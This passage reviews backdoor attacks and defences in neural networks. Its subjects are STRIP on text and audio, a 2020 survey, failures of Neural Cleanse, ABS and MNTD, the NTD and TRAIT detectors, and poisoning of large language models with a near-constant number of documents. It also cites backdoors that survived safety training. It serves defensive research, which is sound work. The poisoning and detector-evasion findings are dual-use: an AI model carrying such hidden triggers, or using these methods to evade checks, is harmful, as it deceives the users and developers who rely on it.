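For text, the method replaces words, because blending two sentences makes no sense. It makes copies of the incoming text and replaces a random 70% of the words in each with words from another text. It picks words that are frequent in that other text but rare elsewhere, since these are likely to affect the prediction most.

The group tested this on networks that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and complaints about financial products into ten categories. The triggers were sets of seven or ten words at fixed positions. If the method replaces 70% of the words, only about two of seven trigger words survive in an average copy, so the method relies on part of the trigger being enough to activate the backdoor. When the group tried triggers of 1 to 15 words, the method missed fewer of the longer ones. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the higher success rate of longer triggers,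 but a longer trigger is also more likely to partly survive.

When there are only two classes, replacement words drawn from a random text often come from the same class as the original and hardly change the prediction. For the film reviews, the group therefore took replacement words only from reviews of the opposite class. At a false rejection rate of 3%, this cut the false acceptance rate from 10.3% to 2.05%.

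Audio is more like images, since the method can add one recording to another. The test used one-second recordings of people saying the digits zero to nine, with a burst of random noise as the trigger.

The table below gives the FAR at three settings of the FRR. An LSTM is a network that processes a sequence step by step, and a CNN is a network that detects local patterns. A 1D CNN works directly on the sequence of words or sound samples, while a 2D CNN works on a picture of the sound's frequencies over time.

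| Task and network | FAR at 5% FRR | FAR at 3% FRR | FAR at 1% FRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LSTM | 0.65% | 2.05% | 7.10% |
| Complaints, LSTM | 1.30% | 3.50% | 19.6% |
| Complaints, 1D CNN | 0.05% | 0.15% | 6.10% |
| Spoken digits, 1D CNN | 4.05% | 5.30% | 7.10% |
| Spoken digits, 2D CNN | 4.65% | 5.45% | 7.80% |

The abstract reports lower averages than these results suggest. It gives an average FAR of 1.1% for text at an FRR of 3%, but the three text models average 1.9%. The 1.1% figure matches the average without the complaints LSTM, which did worst. For audio, the abstract gives 3.55%, which is the result for the 1D CNN alone after excluding triggered recordings that failed to fool the network. Excluding them is reasonable because they do no harm, but the 2D CNN's FAR is still 5.45% without them.

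The method also works outside images, but less well. At a 1% false rejection rate, which was enough for most of the image tests, it missed almost a fifth of the triggered complaints with the LSTM. To catch more of them, a user would probably have to accept three to five false alarms per hundred clean inputs.

The extra time also varied. For film reviews, the check took 49.33 milliseconds with N = 20, about four times as long as an ordinary prediction. For complaints it took 1.4 times as long, and for spoken digits, with N = 10, 1.6 times.

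The sequel did not solve the problem of class-specific triggers, which Gao and colleagues still described as an open challenge.

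## The 2020 survey of backdoors and the research that followed

In July 2020, eight months after the sequel to STRIP, Gao and seven co-authors posted a long survey of backdoor research. They sorted attacks by where the attacker gets in and defences by when they act, then said where they thought the field was going wrong. Much of Gao's later work tests those opinions or acts on them.

### Six points of attack

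| Point of attack | What the attacker tampers with | What this means for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A software library for building models | Potentially the most victims, though the attacker never sees their data or models |
| Outsourced training | The whole training process | The attacker has the most control, and the customer often lacks the skill or computing power to check the result |
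| Pretrained models | A model that others download and adapt | Many victims, but the attacker usually needs some idea of how they will use the model |
| Data collection | Training examples from volunteers or the web | The only case where the defender can inspect the poisoned data |
| Collaborative learning | One participant's contribution to a shared model | Privacy stops the server from looking at participants' data |
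| After deployment | A model already in use | Researchers had studied this relatively little by 2020 |

The point of attack determines which defences are possible. For instance, a company that pays someone else to train its model never sees the poisoned examples, so it can't use a tool that searches training data for them.

### Four kinds of defence

Blind removal treats a model, or its inputs, without first checking for a backdoor. One such method, fine-pruning, deletes the neurons that clean inputs activate least and then retrains the network. As Gao and colleagues point out, this can greatly reduce accuracy, and most models probably have no backdoor to remove.

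Offline inspection examines the training data or the finished model before deployment, and Neural Cleanse is an example of the latter. Online inspection, which includes STRIP, checks inputs or the model's behaviour during use.

After detecting a backdoor, defenders usually remove it by reconstructing the trigger, adding it to correctly labelled images and retraining the model on them. The reconstruction often differs from the real trigger. In the worst case that the survey cites, the real trigger still worked about half the time after retraining.

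Of the 27 defences the survey compares, it lists only STRIP as needing no machine learning expertise. Gao was rating his own method, but the rating is reasonable because STRIP involves no training. One sentence in the survey's description of STRIP mistakenly reverses the pattern reported in the STRIP paper, where triggered inputs have low entropy and clean inputs have high entropy.

### The survey's advice

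Gao and colleagues think defence is far behind attack and will probably stay there. None of the defences they reviewed stopped every backdoor. Most had trouble with large or class-specific triggers, and many worked only on images. Two had mathematical guarantees, but only for triggers that change the input by less than a set amount, and an attacker can exceed that limit. A company can also use a backdoor in its own model as a watermark to prove ownership, and Gao and colleagues expect such watermarks to be hard to remove because no defence works against every backdoor.

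They also predicted that adaptive attacks would soon break new defences, as they had already broken STRIP, Neural Cleanse and others. The single adaptive attack in the original STRIP paper had therefore been a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

Gao and colleagues also advise researchers to state what data, skills and computing power a defender needs. They recommend that suppliers of critical systems collect the data and train the models themselves. A cheaper option is to get several models from different sources and accept only the majority's answer. This can work against backdoors because a backdoor works only in a model that someone has tampered with, whereas adversarial examples often fool several models. They argue that even if Microsoft and Google both supplied backdoored models, the two companies would be unlikely to have picked the same trigger.

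The survey's closing discussion is technical. It covers triggers, threat models and code sharing, but not regulation or longer-term risks from AI.

### Testing three well-known detectors

Two years later, Gao's group tested other researchers' defences. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) reran the published code of three methods that inspect finished models, and found two situations in which each one fails. They used input-agnostic backdoors with small, fixed triggers, which all three methods are supposed to detect. In the tests of the first two methods, the trigger covered about 3.5% of the image.

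To decide whether one of its reconstructed triggers is unusually small, Neural Cleanse calculates an anomaly index:

index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median)

An index above 2 means that the model probably has a backdoor. With only two classes, the index is always 0.67, because the sizes of the two reconstructed triggers are equally far from their median. If the sizes are 10 and 90, for example, the median is 50 and both are 40 away from it, so the index is 40 / (1.4826 × 40), or 0.67. Neural Cleanse therefore never flags a two-class model, even a malware detector with a backdoor. The proof is new, but the survey had already noted that the method needs more than two classes.

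The second problem is network depth. Qiu and colleagues trained a clean and a backdoored version of four networks, with 19 to 152 layers, on both CIFAR10 and traffic signs. Neural Cleanse classified both versions correctly in only one of the eight pairs. It flagged both versions in two pairs and neither in the other five, although every backdoor worked more than 99% of the time. One pair per setting is a small sample, but the gap between the clean and backdoored scores generally shrank as the networks got deeper.

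ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) changes the activity of one neuron at a time to find any that push images towards a single class. It then reconstructs a trigger from the suspicious neurons and flags the model if that trigger works on more than 88% of clean images. ABS missed the backdoor when the attacker had poisoned 11% of the training data, even though the real trigger worked over 99% of the time, but real attacks often poison a few per cent or less. It also failed when the backdoor's effect was spread over many neurons. Qiu and colleagues say they used no adaptive attacks, but this test comes close to one because it targets the assumption ABS relies on.

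MNTD did worst. It trains thousands of small models, some with backdoors, then trains another network to detect which ones have them. Its inventors had mainly reported how well its scores rank backdoored models above clean ones, which doesn't require a cut-off score. A user checking one model needs a cut-off, and the published code calculated it from the test models. When Qiu and colleagues calculated it from the training models instead, accuracy on 512 test models was between 49.8% and 52.5%, about the same as guessing.

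MNTD's ranking also depended on how long the models had been trained. In one test, its ranking score fell from 96% to 50%, which is chance, when the clean test models had eight passes through their training data instead of four. With 40 fully trained models, the score was 43%, and it dropped to 13% when the clean models trained for longer than the backdoored ones, which means MNTD mostly ranked the clean models as more suspicious. It seems to have learned to recognise well-trained models rather than backdoored ones.

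MNTD also shows why the survey recommended that authors consider the defender's resources. Training its 4,096 small models took about 14 hours, while Qiu and colleagues reported that fully training one ordinary network takes about an hour. As with Neural Cleanse, a customer with the resources to do this would have little need to outsource the training.

The evaluation didn't include Gao's detector, STRIP, which checks inputs rather than models.

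### NTD: checking one model with another

Li, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *NTD*, turned the fact that backdoors don't transfer into a detector, with Gao as corresponding author. NTD, short for "non-transferability enabled backdoor detection", needs a second model from a different source, such as a free one downloaded from a reputable company. It checks each image as follows:

1. The model under suspicion assigns the image to a class.
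2. NTD picks a few clean images of that class at random.
3. The second model turns all these images into lists of numbers that describe their features.
4. NTD flags the new image if its features are too unlike those of the others.

If a trigger makes the first model classify a cow as an elephant, the second model still detects little similarity between the cow and the elephants in the comparison set.

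This is close to the survey's proposal for a vote, but with one extra model, which doesn't have to be trained for the same task. Li and colleagues cite the survey but present non-transferability as their own observation. Gao, Zhi Zhang and Anmin Fu worked on both papers, so the idea probably came from the survey.

On faces, with a threshold meant to give an FRR of 1%, NTD had a FAR of 1.9% for one trigger and 2.2% for another. For traffic signs, with an intended FRR of 5%, the FARs were 3.5% and 2.5%. NTD did worse when classes looked alike. Horses, cattle, sheep and dogs share many features, so when the group chose comparison images for one of these classes, it left out the other three. Even so, NTD missed 23.5% of triggered images that the first model had classified as dogs.

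A system can do better by letting people try again. If the threshold is so strict that it rejects 20% of clean photographs, a genuine user who gets three independent attempts would fail all of them only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). An attacker also gets three attempts, but each is very unlikely to succeed. In the test on cats, three attempts gave an FRR of 1.7% and a FAR of 0.4%.

In principle, NTD can catch class-specific triggers, which STRIP can't, because NTD only checks whether an image resembles its predicted class. The argument is a good one, but Li and colleagues did not train any backdoored models to test it. They put triggers on images and assumed that the model would always output the attacker's class.

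### Is in-house training enough?

Avoiding backdoors by doing everything in-house is much harder with a large language model, because even a developer that trains its own model takes much of the text from the public web. In 2020, a careful company could reasonably expect to avoid most backdoors this way. The survey gives OpenAI's GPT-2, trained on web pages shared on Reddit, as an example of data collection that an attacker might exploit.

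Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed roughly the same across these sizes. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison.

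An attacker who needed to control 0.1% of the largest dataset would have to control 260 million tokens. Planting a fixed number of documents is much easier, and as datasets grow, the developer has to find those documents among more clean text. In-house training still keeps out a dishonest contractor, but it doesn't prevent this attack unless the developer can also vet the data.

The result weakens the case for voting as well. Two companies that collect the same poisoned pages could train models with the same backdoor, and those models would agree on the wrong answer. NTD has the same weakness, since it relies on the second model not sharing the first one's backdoor.

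### Detecting backdoors in language models

The largest test of the survey's pessimistic conclusions was TrojAI, an IARPA programme that began in 2020. Research teams built detectors, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and other evaluators tested them on hidden sets of clean and backdoored models, which provides better evidence than a team's test of its own method.

In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) largely agree with the survey. Detectors that worked on images often failed on language, and no one could be certain of having removed a backdoor completely. They call large language models a "security crisis" because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. They also cite the *Sleeper Agents* study, in which backdoors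 survived safety training and some training taught models to recognise their triggers better. They recommend combining several safeguards, including checks on where data and models come from, input filtering and continuous monitoring.

Reese and colleagues were more positive about reconstructing triggers, the approach Neural Cleanse uses. They describe it as arguably the most successful method in the programme's competition, especially as the models grew. That is hard to reconcile with Neural Cleanse's failures on deep networks, unless the later methods had fixed them. Either way, the group's 2022 results don't justify dismissing the whole approach.

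There has also been progress since for at least one type of language model, the masked diffusion model, which starts with a blank answer and fills in many words at once instead of writing from left to right. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents UNMASK, a detector for these models, which hides each word of a prompt in turn. A trigger should stand out because hiding it changes the predicted answer a lot and because the surrounding words give little reason to expect it.

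Across 40 backdoored models, UNMASK caught 99.3% of triggered prompts at an FRR of 5%, while the best of seven older methods caught 54.8%. Retraining with the detected trigger then cut the attacks' average success rate from 95% to 1%. When Wang and colleagues simulated an attacker who tried to hide the trigger's effect on the predicted answer, the backdoor's success rate fell from 82% to 6%, so evading the detector largely disabled the attack. This is a counterexample to the survey's prediction about adaptive attacks, although the defence is new and its designers chose the attack themselves. UNMASK also depends on abilities that ordinary left-to-right models don't have.

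STRIP was one of the seven older methods, and it did about as well as random guessing. On equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, it was right between 47% and 51% of the time in every group of tests. Wang and colleagues had to adapt it to a kind of model that didn't exist in 2019, so these results are little evidence of how well STRIP works on image classifiers. They do show that its central idea can't simply be applied to models that write text, probably because a long answer has no single predicted class that could stay the same.

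### Attacks, hardware and adversarial examples

Gao's group also supported the survey's view with research on attacks. CASSOCK and a 2024 paper on "horizontal class" backdoors showed that existing defences miss some backdoors. Another 2024 article, listed in *Publications (full list)*, covers adaptive attacks by the companies that customers pay to train their models.

Two other papers from that year applied hardware security to neural networks. *DeepTheft* relies on power measurements, as Gao's earlier attack on PUFs did, and *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* introduces an attack called FrameFlip.

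His 2026 publications include a method for training decision-tree models on several participants' data while protecting their privacy. His main recent project as first author is about adversarial examples, which need no backdoor. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect them using old versions of the model. The University of Western Australia lists the paper as accepted in January 2026 by *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing*.

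A network changes with each of its many passes through the training data, and developers usually throw away the intermediate versions. The group's detector, TRAIT, keeps about 100 of them, runs each new input through them all, and calculates the loss for each version, a measure of how far the output is from the correct answer. Nobody knows the correct answer for a new input, so TRAIT uses the finished model's prediction instead. The result is a curve of the loss over the course of training. The curves of adversarial examples differ from those of clean inputs, and Gao and colleagues call these differences "temporal imprints".

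The two sets of curves overlap a good deal, sometimes severely. To make the differences clearer, TRAIT filters out noise and applies a Fourier transform, which separates a curve into slow and fast fluctuations. A final network, trained only on clean inputs, flags anything unusual. Like STRIP, TRAIT needs no examples of the attack.

Gao and colleagues tested the detection method against 12 attacks on nine datasets of images, text, audio and numerical data. Detection accuracy was above 97% in every case, and often around 99%, at a false rejection rate of 1%. They report that the method also withstood strong adaptive attacks, even when the attacker could access the intermediate versions.

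But the defender needs those versions. A company that trains its own models can save them, but a customer who buys a finished model usually can't get them, and a dishonest supplier could provide fakes. TRAIT is therefore most useful to developers who follow the survey's advice and train in-house, while STRIP was designed for people who can't.
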